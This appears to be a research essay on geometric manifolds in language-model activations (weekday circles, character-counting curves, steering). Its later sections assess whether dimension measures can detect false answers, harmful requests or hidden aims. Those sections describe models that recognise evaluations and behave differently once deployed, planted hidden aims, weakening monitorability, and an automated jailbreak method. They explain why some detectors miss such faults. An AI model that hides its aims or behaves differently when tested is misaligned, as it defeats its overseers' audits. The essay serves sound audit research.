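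The intervention shows that a plane can hold enough information for the model to identify the day mentioned in the question. The probe's good fit is weaker evidence for a circle, because seven averages span at most six dimensions and the probe uses five. Even if the averages were in random positions, the probe would capture about five sixths of a perfect circle's variance. Calendar order is less likely to arise by chance, because seven days can be arranged around a loop in 360 different orders, and twelve months in about 20 million.

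### Why similar concepts form a curve

Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks* traces the circle to the training text, in which "Monday" occurs near "Sunday" and "Tuesday" more often than near other days. A calculation shows how this could produce a circle. Suppose each day's vector has length 1, and its dot products with the vectors for days one, two and three steps away are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. Because these similarities depend only on the number of steps, the days' coordinates along each principal axis follow a wave around the week. After centring, there are two axes each for waves with one, two and three cycles per week, and the variances per axis are in the proportions 1.35, 0.54 and 0.30. The two one-cycle axes hold 62% of the variance, and plotting the days on them places the days at the corners of a regular heptagon.

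We should expect a circle whenever similarity falls with distance around a cycle, whether or not the model does arithmetic with days.

Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) give a more general theory in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*. They treat a concept as a set of values with distances between them, such as hues on a colour wheel. If each value has its own direction, and nearby values have nearby directions, the directions form a shape with the same topology as the concept, so hues form a loop and years form an open curve.

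To relate the lengths as well, they assume that for two values a small distance s apart, the cosine between their directions is about 1 − cs², where c is a constant. The squared distance between two vectors of length 1 is 2 minus twice their cosine, so here it is about 2cs². A small step of size s in the concept is therefore a step of about √(2c) × s in activation space. Adding up these steps shows that the length of any path along the manifold is proportional to the length of the matching path through the concept, however the manifold bends.

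The bends may be useful because they let the next layer read off more complicated functions of a number using a weighted sum of activations. If the activations lie along a straight line as the number changes, a weighted sum can give only linear functions of it. A curve can have further coordinates for the number's square and cube, which the sum can then include.

In GPT-2, twentieth-century years lay along their curve in nearly calendar order (rank correlation above 0.99). Distances along the curve didn't match ordinary time, but they matched much better, with a correlation of 0.99, when Modell and colleagues measured time by the logarithm of 2019 (the year GPT-2 came out) minus the year. On that scale, the decade from 1989 to 1999 is 4.6 times as long as the one from 1900 to 1910. The logarithmic scale is plausible, but they chose it after the simpler one had failed, so it needs testing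 on other models with other release dates.

### A curve that counts characters

The character-counting curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku is the best case of researchers explaining both a shape and what the model uses it for. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026, first published by Anthropic in October 2025), Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues studied how the model continues text whose lines have a fixed width. The model receives tokens, not characters, so it has to compute how many characters the current line contains, how wide the lines are and whether the next word fits.

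The researchers averaged the activations after layer 2 for each count from 1 to 150. Six principal components captured 95% of the variance among the 150 averages, which followed a twisting curve. Ten sparse-autoencoder-style features covered the curve, each responding most strongly over one range of counts, much as an animal's place cell responds in one part of a room. A linear probe also predicted the count with an R² of 0.985, so a good linear readout doesn't mean the representation is a straight line.

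Removing the six dimensions greatly worsened predictions only where the next token was a line break. Replacing the average for the true count with the average for another count in only those dimensions changed whether the model ended the line.

Several attention heads then compare the count with the line width. If both were points on a unit circle, with the count at angle a and the width at angle b, their dot product would be cos(a − b), which is largest when the angles match. Rotating one point beforehand would move the peak, so that a head responds most when, say, five characters remain. If both quantities lay on a straight line, the dot product would be their ordinary product, which keeps growing and has no peak. In the model, one such head raises the cosine between the best-matching count and width directions from about 0.25 to almost 1. Heads with different offsets respond at different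 distances from the end of the line.

Later layers represent the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word along nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit on the line from words that don't. On real text, a boundary computed from the averages ranks a place that needs a line break above one that doesn't 91% of the time.

*Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* repeats part of this work on models with public weights. It finds similar hill-shaped features. It also finds that a model's size alone doesn't determine how well it breaks lines.

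### Moving along the curve

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) asked whether moving an activation along a curve gives more natural answers than moving it in a straight line. Their main example uses Llama 3.1 8B and questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?"

The researchers first averaged the activations in layer 28 of 32 over all questions with the same answer. The average for Friday includes "four days after Monday" and "two days after Wednesday". They then reduced the activations to 64 principal components and drew a smooth closed curve through the seven averages in calendar order.

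They made a second curve from the model's outputs. For each question, they recorded the probability of each day and put the remaining probability into an eighth category, "other". They averaged the distributions for questions with the same answer, took the square root of each probability and again drew a curve in calendar order. The square roots turn the Hellinger distance, a standard measure of the difference between distributions, into ordinary distance.

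To steer the model from Monday to Friday, the researchers replaced its activation with 50 points along the first curve, one at a time, and recorded the output for each. They did the same with 50 points on the straight line between the Monday and Friday averages. In Goodfire's demonstration, the curved path moves probability from Monday through Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday to Friday, while the straight path moves some of it to tokens that aren't days.

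The geometry of the circle may explain this. On a circle of radius 1, the midpoint of the straight line from Monday to Friday is only 0.22 from the centre and between 0.8 and 1.2 from every day, so it isn't a good match for any of them.

The researchers scored each path by adding up how far its outputs lay from the nearest point on the output curve, using the Bhattacharyya distance described earlier. Lower scores mean more natural outputs. The researchers also tested months, letters of the alphabet and people's ages, but scores can be compared only within a row.

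| Concept | Score, curved path | Score, straight path | Distance correlation, curved | Distance correlation, straight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 | 0.999 | 0.36 |

The curved path scored 2.8 times better on average. The last two columns show how well distances between activations match distances along the output curve. Wurgaft and colleagues take the high correlations for curved paths as evidence that the two spaces share a geometry. For weekdays, this evidence is weaker than it seems because they drew both curves in calendar order, so Monday is one step from Tuesday and three from Thursday on each. If the steps are about equal, the correlation will be close to 1 even if the seven averages don't form a circle.

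The steering comparison has a similar weakness. The curved path from Monday to Friday passes through the real averages for Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday, while the straight path does not. It would be fairer to compare the curved path with a series of short straight pushes from each day to the next, because that would separate the benefit of a smooth curve from the benefit of visiting the days in order.

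Running the experiment backwards gives better evidence. Wurgaft and colleagues chose a path along the output curve and searched for activations that would produce it, without requiring them to follow the activation curve. For weekdays, the activations they found matched a path along the activation curve with an R² of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for a straight line. The match was weakest for ages, with an R² of 0.47 for the curve and 0.24 for a straight line.

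Llama also learned an imaginary 5 × 5 grid of words from random walks in the prompt. Moving along one axis of the fitted surface changed the predicted column and left the row nearly unchanged. In a small network that predicts video of a car in a valley, steering the activations along the curve moved the car smoothly up the hill, while steering them in a straight line blurred the car and then made it jump.

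Like the monkeys' cursor experiments, this test compares activity on and off a manifold. But the monkeys had to produce new patterns themselves, whereas here the experimenter sets every unit directly. A bad result off the manifold therefore shows that later layers handle the pattern poorly, but not whether the model could have produced it by itself.

### Seven states or a ring

The data contain only the seven averages, so the curve between Monday and Tuesday comes from the method the researchers used to draw it. Engels and colleagues had some evidence that positions between the averages are meaningful. In Mistral 7B, "very early on Monday" moved the activation towards Sunday, and "very late on Monday" moved it towards Tuesday.

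Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, make the most serious objection to this reading. They steered Llama 3.1 8B around the weekday circle in equal steps, but at layer 2 instead of layer 28. The model's output barely changed near each day and changed rapidly in between. The same happened with the arithmetic questions that Wurgaft and colleagues used. Few layers remain after layer 28 to turn small changes into jumps, so smooth outputs from steering there don't prove that the model treats the circle as continuous.

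Gupta and colleagues then looked for anything that might occupy the gaps:

- **Time of day.** Stating a clock time moved the activation by at most 6.3° around the circle, although neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as far. Steering halfway to the next day changed the hour the model predicted by less than 0.02 hours, whereas a push of equal size in a direction outside the circle's plane changed it by one to two hours.
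- **Uncertainty.** With sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", activations moved towards the centre along one day's spoke and did not settle between the two days.
- **Ordinary text.** Activations for the same day varied widely in web text. Most of the variation disappeared after the researchers subtracted the shift that the preceding words caused for all seven days alike, which left seven clusters.

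This is good evidence against weekdays as a continuous clock, though the sensitivity measurements should be read with caution. Part of the seven-click pattern comes from the output scores of the weekday tokens, and a smaller pattern remains without them. Weekdays are also an easy case for the objection because there are only seven. Colours, ages and character counts could still form continuous curves. The objection also doesn't affect the calendar order, since the shortest loop through the seven averages followed it every time Gupta and colleagues fitted the circle.

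Estimating intrinsic dimension with TwoNN can't show whether the days of the week form a circle. Seven evenly spaced points on a circle each have two nearest neighbours at the same distance, so the ratio of those distances is always 1, its logarithm is 0 and the TwoNN formula divides by zero. Kam, Bessafi and Cadet (2026), in *Symmetry without a manifold*, prove that TwoNN fails on any finite set of points that looks the same from each of them. Adding a little noise produces an estimate, but the estimate grows as the noise shrinks. In a small network trained on modular arithmetic, it was 68 dimensions in a 64-dimensional space.

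The proof doesn't apply to a truly continuous ring, so it doesn't undermine the grid-cell torus. It does apply if a neuroscientist shows an animal twelve evenly spaced directions and analyses the twelve average responses, provided the responses are as symmetrical as the directions. The case for a weekday circle relies on the order of the days and on interventions, not on TwoNN, so the proof doesn't weaken it. However, a TwoNN estimate near 1 would add no evidence for the circle.

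### A circle that doesn't do the arithmetic

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama 3.1 8B answers "six months after August" by treating August as 8, adding 6 to get 14 and then converting 14 to February. Small networks trained only on modular arithmetic often add by rotating around a circle, which in this example would mean turning six steps around the months.

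Their best evidence comes from transplanting activity between prompts. When they copied the relevant part of the activation from "six months after August" into an ordinary addition prompt, the model tended to answer 14, or sometimes 114. Month questions with sums of 3 and 15 both have March as the answer, but transplanting their activations produced different numbers. On a circle of twelve months, 3 and 15 would be the same point, so the model can't be storing the sum on that circle.

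The addition takes place in layer 18, largely in 28 units, about 0.2% of the layer's feed-forward block. Switching them off cut accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the others in the block left it at 86%. The units fall into groups that respond to the sum in cycles of 2, 5, 10 and larger round numbers. These cycles are also circles, but their periods match decimal numbers rather than weeks or years. Feucht and colleagues could shift the answers to weekday and month questions by steering with these cycles, although they had to amplify the signal tenfold.

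This means the earlier interventions moved the input and the output of the addition. Engels and colleagues moved the circle at the token for the starting day, and Wurgaft and colleagues moved the circle for the finished answer. Both circles affect the answer, but neither performs the addition. Feucht and colleagues found no weekday circle between these two stages, at the last token in layer 18, and one became reliably detectable there only in layers 22 to 25. They studied only one model, so Mistral 7B may work differently.

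Langdon, Genkin and Engel similarly wrote in a 2023 review that a manifold can make the activity of many neurons in the brain interpretable, but that the matching structure in their connections remains difficult to find. For Claude's line breaking, researchers have identified the attention heads that build and rotate the curve. For weekdays, tracing the circuit showed that the explanation suggested by the circle was wrong.

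### Looking for curves nobody has named

Researchers found most of these shapes by starting with a known list of days, years or counts. Modell and colleagues admit that proposing a structure and then testing it doesn't scale, and that for a concept such as emotion it is hard to know what structure to propose. Gurnee and colleagues first studied line breaking with probes alone and made little progress, because they were probing for plausible quantities that the model doesn't represent cleanly. They found the counting curve after tracing which features influenced the prediction of a line break.

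Sparse autoencoders need no such list, but they can break a curve into pieces. Three directions 120° apart are enough to rebuild every point on a flat circle, with at most two active at a time. If the sparsity penalty allows only one active direction at a time, keeping the error within 10% takes 32 directions. Someone who inspects these 32 narrow detectors one by one won't see the circle. Gurnee and colleagues call the extra work of piecing such fragments together a "complexity tax".

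*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) tested five types of sparse autoencoder on Llama 3.1 8B. None used a compact set of features for each curve. Among the features for calendar years, some responded to the same final digit in every decade, and others carried information about the decade. Together the features preserved the curve's shape, but they were numerous and partly redundant.

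To reassemble them without a prior hypothesis, the researchers looked at which features are active together. Grouping features by direction, as Engels and colleagues did, can fail because features on opposite sides of a circle point in opposite directions. Bhalla and colleagues instead set sᵢ to +1 if feature i is active and −1 if it isn't, and fitted a model from physics, the Ising model:

probability of a pattern ∝ exp(Σ hᵢsᵢ + Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ)

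The terms hᵢ account for how often each feature is active overall. A large positive Jᵢⱼ means that two features tend to be active together, and a large negative one means that they exclude each other, as detectors for Monday and Thursday would. A large value of either sign suggests that the two features belong to the same curve.

The method recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias that the researchers already knew about, and a new one for the degree of measurement error and imprecision in scientific text. They still call this kind of reconstruction unreliable, because many features respond to several things at once and make the links less clear. Steering along the new curve would be a useful next test. If the curve represents imprecision, the model's descriptions of a measurement should become steadily more or less exact.

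## Looking for falsehood, harmful requests and hidden aims in a model's geometry

Unlike weekdays and years, most faults that worry an auditor don't come with a list of values to plot. A model may state something false, help with a harmful request or pursue an aim its developer never intended, and nobody may know beforehand what such a fault looks like in the activations.

### Why auditors want to look inside

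Giving a model tasks and watching what it does is less likely to reveal such faults if the model behaves differently when it detects signs of a test. Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, warns that a model capable of deception could recognise an evaluation, appear harmless during it and behave differently once in use. The model's written reasoning may never show that it detected these signs, so Apollo argues that outside evaluators need access to the model's internals.

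Anthropic already uses such access. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how an investigator with interpretability tools examined audit transcripts from Claude Mythos 5.2, and a judge scored each one from 1 to 10 for signs that the model thought it was being tested. A score of 6 or more means that the internal readouts connect this suspicion to a concrete choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32 to 36% for three other recent Claude models. According to cheema, Anthropic hardly estimates how much the suspicion changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

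The monitors used to catch misbehaving AI agents are often language models, and they read an agent's actions and its written reasoning. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that several of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that some of these properties are weakening faster than they had expected.

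Anthropic's readouts are used to detect a state that somebody has already named. A dimension count would be very useful if it worked, because it could be used without anyone naming the fault first.

### A standard for audits

Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues distinguish audits before deployment from monitoring during use and investigations after an incident in *Loss of Oversight*. Developers of a method for any of these should first state the fault it is meant to detect. They then need cases with the fault and cases without it, and whoever applies the method must not know which are which. A network has dozens of layers and there are many ways to measure dimension, so someone who knows the answers can nearly always find a combination of layer and measure that fits them.

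Most studies in this area report the AUROC, the chance that a method scores a randomly chosen faulty case higher than a randomly chosen sound one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect method gives 1. A method with a respectable AUROC can still be useless in practice, because an auditor can tolerate only a limited number of false alarms. Suppose the scores of sound and faulty cases follow bell curves of equal width, and the auditor sets the threshold so that 1% of sound cases trigger an alarm.

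| AUROC | Share of faulty cases caught |
|---|---|
| 0.56 | 1.7% |
| 0.75 | 8.5% |
| 0.87 | 23% |
| 0.95 | 50% |

Even in the last row, most alarms are false when faults are rare. If one case in 1,000 is faulty, only about one alarm in 21 is real.

If the auditor is judging whole models, each model counts as one case, however many prompts it answers. Someone guessing which five of ten models are faulty has a 1 in 252 chance of getting them all right, so ten models are enough to show that a method does better than chance, but too few to show that its false-alarm rate is low. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5% requires testing the method on 59 sound models with no false alarms.

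Researchers should also compare the method with a linear probe and an ordinary behavioural test on the same cases. If asking the model a question works just as well, there is little reason to measure its activations.

### Local dimension and false answers

Yin, Srinivasa and Chang (2024) made the best-known attempt to detect falsehood from dimension alone, in *Characterizing Truthfulness in Large Language Model Generations with Local Intrinsic Dimension*. They had Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion weights answer 2,000 questions from each of four datasets, and recorded one activation per answer, at its last token. They then used the Levina–Bickel estimator to estimate a separate dimension for each answer, instead of averaging over the whole cloud of activations.

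They expected false answers to have higher dimensions. They reasoned that a true answer resembles ordinary human text, while a false one mixes the human text of the question with the model's own invention. Using dimension to detect false answers gave an average AUROC of 0.746 for the smaller model and 0.764 for the larger. Semantic entropy, which samples several answers and measures how much their meanings differ, scored 0.694 and 0.736. A classifier trained on 3,000 labelled examples scored only about 0.61 and 0.62.

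This measure is not very local. Yin and colleagues used 500 neighbours out of 2,000 answers, and detection kept improving as the number of neighbours approached the size of the dataset. With that many neighbours, the estimate may depend more on how unusual an answer is than on the shape of the manifold around it. For example, the formula gives a dimension of about 19 for an answer far from all the others, at distances spread evenly between 9 and 10, but only about 1.3 if the distances range evenly from 1 to 10.

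Later tests were much less favourable. In *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026) tried the measure on versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B trained to follow instructions, using five question datasets. They also trained probes (here, small neural networks) on 9,000 labelled answers per dataset, with several rules for choosing the layer. They ran everything twice, reading the activation once at the end of the whole answer and once at the end of its first sentence. The table gives average AUROCs.

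| Method | Llama, whole answer | Llama, first sentence | Mistral, whole answer | Mistral, first sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local intrinsic dimension | 0.530 | 0.584 | 0.558 | 0.563 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.531 | 0.749 | 0.656 | 0.658 |
| Probe, layer with highest effective rank | 0.686 | 0.821 | 0.739 | 0.752 |
| Probe, layer with highest TwoNN estimate | 0.684 | 0.850 | 0.807 | 0.840 |
| Probe, first lasting peak of TwoNN | 0.725 | 0.875 | 0.853 | 0.869 |
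| Probe, layer with lowest validation loss | 0.725 | 0.875 | 0.846 | 0.866 |

Local dimension performs about as well as guessing in all four columns. The disagreement may come partly from how the researchers decided which answers were false. Yin and colleagues used a cut-off of 0.5 on ROUGE-L, which measures how much an answer's wording overlaps with the reference answer. In the usual version of that measure, a correct two-word answer inside an eight-word sentence scores 0.4 and would count as false, so the method could have been detecting wordiness. But Yin and colleagues report that their results held up with other criteria, so this is at most part of the explanation. The models also differ, since Llama 2 had no instruction training here.

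In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that local dimension did similarly poorly on other data. They gave 11 models questions from TruthfulQA, a dataset built around popular misconceptions, with a correct or incorrect answer already filled in. Linear probes had AUROCs between 0.80 and 0.97, while local dimension reached only 0.51 to 0.58. A trained classifier looked like the weaker method three years ago more because of the classifier used then than because of any general weakness in probes.

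None of these experiments tests for lying. A model that gives a wrong date may have learned the wrong date, and Cho and colleagues' models didn't write the answers. To test for deception, researchers would need cases in which a model demonstrably has the right answer but gives a different one.

### Two clouds of the same shape

Cho and colleagues' analysis also suggests why dimension fails here. They averaged the activations for correct answers and for incorrect ones, then assigned each new answer to the closer average. This did about as well as a trained probe, and classifiers that also used the shapes of the two clouds of activations did no better. The difference between correct and incorrect answers is therefore mostly a shift in position, which dimension doesn't measure.

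A shift is exactly what dimension measures ignore. Take a cloud of activations for correct answers and add the same vector v to every point to get the cloud for incorrect answers. For any two points x and y,

(x + v) − (y + v) = x − y

so all the distances within the cloud stay the same, and so does its covariance matrix. The two clouds have the same participation ratio, effective rank and TwoNN estimate. If they lie far enough apart that each answer's neighbours come from its own cloud, local dimension can't tell them apart either. A probe separates them easily.

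Finding the shift requires a small number of labelled examples. In GPT-2, the smallest model, the rule based on two averages had an AUROC of 0.60 with 5 labelled examples, 0.69 with 25 and 0.76 with 100. Cho and colleagues first reduced the activations to the directions most closely related to correctness. Detection worked best with two to eight directions, depending on the model, and got worse with more. GPT-2's AUROC fell from 0.76 with three directions to 0.62 with 32, because the extra directions varied for reasons unrelated to correctness.

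Probes can transfer poorly between datasets. When Cho and colleagues trained a probe on one dataset and applied it to another, the AUROC ranged from 0.39 to 0.66, where 0.5 is chance. Training on several datasets raised it to between 0.73 and 0.91 in instruction-trained models with at least a billion weights. On ordinary questions, as opposed to those about popular misconceptions, the probes only matched methods that use the model's output, such as semantic entropy, so an auditor who wants to catch ordinary factual errors might not need the activations.

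### Fifty-five kinds of harm

In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) looked for the geometry of harmful requests in Llama 3.1 8B. They trained 55 linear probes on the model's activations, one for each kind of harm, such as employment scams, racial hate and weapons. The training data for each probe came from ten harmful prompts and ten harmless ones from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. The probes classified about 90% of held-out activations correctly.

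The researchers then asked how many dimensions the 55 probes span. A single direction held at least 95% of the squared length of their weights in every layer but one, and Shah and colleagues conclude that harmfulness occupies a subspace of very low rank. (They call this count "effective rank", but it uses a fixed threshold, unlike the entropy measure of the same name.)

The design could produce this result even if the model represents 55 quite different harms. Write each probe's weights as a shared part plus a part of its own:

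wₖ = a + bₖ

If the parts bₖ are equally long and unrelated to one another and to a, the first direction holds about |a|² / (|a|² + |b|²) of the total. That share reaches 95% when a is about 4.4 times as long as each bₖ. The shared part, a, can include harmfulness, but also anything else that distinguishes the harmful prompts from the Alpaca prompts, such as their length, tone or phrasing. The words that triggered the probes suggest that they picked up some of these other differences. In one layer, the weapons probe scored "the" at 0.94 out of 1 and "terrorism" at 0.88.

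A second experiment shows that the single dimension is more a property of the probes than of the model. Shah and colleagues removed each probe's direction from the activations and trained a new probe on what was left. The new probes were still about 87% accurate. If harmfulness occupied only one dimension, they should have done no better than chance.

On new data, average accuracy dropped to 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. The harmless half of that test consisted of school mathematics problems, which are easy to tell apart from harmful requests. A more realistic test would include harmless questions on dangerous subjects, such as how to store pesticides safely, because those would cause false alarms.

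Steering gave mixed results too. Pushing activations away from the main direction cut the success rate of AutoDAN, an automated method for getting around a model's safety training, from 94% to 50% in Llama. The rate stayed at 100% in Qwen2 7B.

Shah and colleagues counted dimensions among the probes' weights, and the activations in the same layers could have almost any dimension. Their work therefore doesn't quite support Chun and colleagues, who cite it as a reason to track dimension across the layers of a language model for safety.

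### Ninety-nine to one

There is a more basic objection to auditing by dimension. Suppose that the activity in a layer varies along two axes. The topic of the conversation accounts for 99% of the variance, and whether the model takes the conversation for a test accounts for 1%. The participation ratio is

1 / (0.99² + 0.01²) = 1.02

Without the second signal it would be exactly 1. The effective rank is 1.06, so it is hardly more sensitive. If "this is a test" is either true or false while topics vary continuously, the activations form two parallel lines, which have the same intrinsic dimension as one line. With enough conversations, nearly every point's two nearest neighbours are on its own line, so TwoNN also gives about 1.

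A linear probe can read the second signal perfectly by giving the topic axis no weight and separating points by which line they are on. Variance doesn't matter as long as the signal is clearly distinguishable from the noise.

An exact count of axes would change from one to two. Chun and colleagues note the general case, in which D axes have equal variance and another axis adds a little more. The exact count then rises by one, while the participation ratio changes only in proportion to the added variance. But the exact count isn't a practical alternative, because nearly every axis in real activations has some variance, which puts the count close to the number of units whatever the model does.

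The example is extreme, but the participation ratio also changes little in a layer with more dimensions. If a layer has 50 equal axes and gains a new one with 1% of the total variance, the ratio rises from 50 to 50.8. Ordinary post-training moves a model's effective rank up and down, as it did in Tülu, so an auditor would have no good reason to attribute a 1.5% change to a fault.

Even a large change in dimension wouldn't reveal its cause. A rise might come from a new aim, a new language in the training data or a longer system prompt. Cho and colleagues chose their two to eight directions for their relation to correctness, but couldn't say what each direction meant. Their method identifies the subspace but not the axes within it. If one axis stood for "true" and another for "commonly repeated", rotating both by 45 degrees would give two mixtures that describe the subspace equally well.

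The probe's advantage depends on having labels, which are hard to get for test awareness because nobody can look up whether the model took a particular conversation for a test. A researcher can train a probe to distinguish evaluation prompts from ordinary conversations, but the probe may learn differences in formatting instead.

### Layers and checkpoints worth a closer look

Defenders of dimensionality could still argue that measuring it helps auditors decide where to look, even if it can't serve as a detector of falsehood, harmful requests or hidden aims. The measurement needs no labels and little computation, and anyone with the checkpoints can track it through training.

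Wang and colleagues provide the best evidence for this. In the models they studied, the TwoNN estimate often peaks in the middle layers and again near the output, where the peak is sometimes higher. They suggest that the first peak reflects abstract meaning and the second reflects the wording of the next token. Their rule chooses the layer at the first peak, unless the estimate climbs steadily over the next several layers to a higher value. Probes trained at the chosen layer did better than probes at the layer with the highest dimension, as the table shows.

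Wang and colleagues' rule for choosing a layer improves only slightly on the ordinary method, which is to train a probe at every layer and keep the one with the lowest validation loss (its error on answers set aside for this choice). The two methods gave nearly the same AUROC on questions. The rule did better on summaries, with an AUROC of 0.771 against 0.712 for Mistral and 0.608 against 0.591 for Llama. It took about 10 seconds for all 32 layers of Llama, while the ordinary method took about 30. Choosing the layer with the rule needs no labels, but training the probe afterwards does, and someone who already has 9,000 labelled answers can use them to try every layer.

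In the same experiments, the intrinsic dimension at the chosen layers hardly changed even when correct and incorrect answers became easier to separate. Moving the probe from the end of Llama's answer to the end of its first sentence raised the average AUROC from 0.725 to 0.875, mainly because Llama often kept writing after it had answered and sometimes contradicted itself.

Yin and colleagues suggest using local dimension to choose checkpoints, but the evidence for this is weaker still. They trained Llama 2 7B to follow instructions for 3,000 steps and measured the model every 300 steps. Accuracy on one dataset, TriviaQA, dipped at steps 600 and 1,800, and so did the average local dimension. But in a series of unrelated random values, any given point is lower than both its neighbours a third of the time, so the dimension would dip at both steps by chance one time in nine. A second dataset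 also showed a dip in both measures at step 1,800, which adds a little support, although it comes from the same training run.

Yin and colleagues associate a lower dimension with truth when comparing answers, but dimension rose across checkpoints as the model became more accurate. An auditor therefore can't tell whether a higher dimension is a good or bad sign without knowing whether the comparison is between answers or checkpoints.

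I would still expect some use for dimension as an inexpensive alarm during training.

A sudden jump that doesn't occur in comparable runs gives a developer a reason to examine the checkpoints on either side. How often such jumps accompany real faults is unknown, and the experiments on false answers can't settle it.

### Whole models with a hidden aim

Fine-tuning on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, can make a language model behave badly in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers can also plant an aim in a model and test whether an auditor finds it. Both situations suit the standard set out above, because the people who trained the model know what they did to it.

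The experiments of Yin, Wang, Cho and Shah don't cover either situation. They classify single answers or prompts, and none compares a model that has a planted aim with a copy that lacks it. Their AUROCs therefore don't show how well dimension would do at this task.

The argument about shifted clouds does apply here. If fine-tuning adds roughly the same vector to the activations for every prompt, the cloud moves without changing shape, and no dimension measure based on centred data or distances between points will detect the shift. The shift could still change the model's behaviour a great deal, since steering works by adding a vector to the activations.

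An auditor who also has the model from before the fine-tuning can do better by running the same prompts through both versions and subtracting. If x is an activation in the earlier version and x′ the matching one in the later version, the difference is

x′ − x = v

for every prompt. The topic, which took up 99% of the variance in the earlier example, cancels because both versions read the same text. The average difference then gives the direction of the change, which the auditor can test by steering the earlier model along it. In practice the differences will also contain whatever harmless things the model learned, so the auditor needs other fine-tuned copies for comparison. Outside auditors may not have the earlier version at all.

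A fair test of dimension could use 120 fine-tuned copies of one small model. Sixty would learn a narrow but harmless task, and the other sixty would learn a task of the same length and style that also gives them the fault. Someone who doesn't know which copies have the fault would then rank them all by the change in their participation ratio, by their average differences, by a probe trained on separate models and by their answers to a fixed set of questions. If none of the sixty harmless copies triggered an alarm, that would be just enough to support a false-alarm rate below 5%.

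The choice of prompts would matter as much as the choice of measure. If the aim affects the activations only when a particular company's name appears, and no prompt contains that name, all four methods will fail.

### Borrowing from neuroscience

The case for using neuroscience methods in safety work is that both fields study large networks whose units have no obvious individual meaning, and each has developed tools that the other hardly knows. Neuroscientists have dealt with small samples, noise and misleading averages for decades. Chun and colleagues developed their correction for sample size in response to these problems, and it works on Llama 3 without modification. Earlier measures of overall dimension couldn't handle small samples and noise together, a problem for which Chun and colleagues cite Mineault and colleagues' 2024 work on neuroscience and AI safety.

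The case against auditing models with manifold methods is that neuroscientists often count dimensions because they lack better options. Someone with a model's weights can train a probe, change an activation or trace a circuit, and a participation ratio is a poor substitute for these more direct methods.

The second argument applies more strongly to dimension counts than to the rest of the toolkit. Null models and corrections for sample size are useful whatever an auditor measures, and manifold capacity is more relevant to detection than dimension is.

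The order of steps in the cursor experiments is also worth copying. Sadtler and colleagues estimated the manifold before they measured what the monkeys could learn. An auditor could similarly take a set of fine-tuned models, use only their activations to predict which ones will misbehave on unseen prompts, and write down those predictions before running the prompts.
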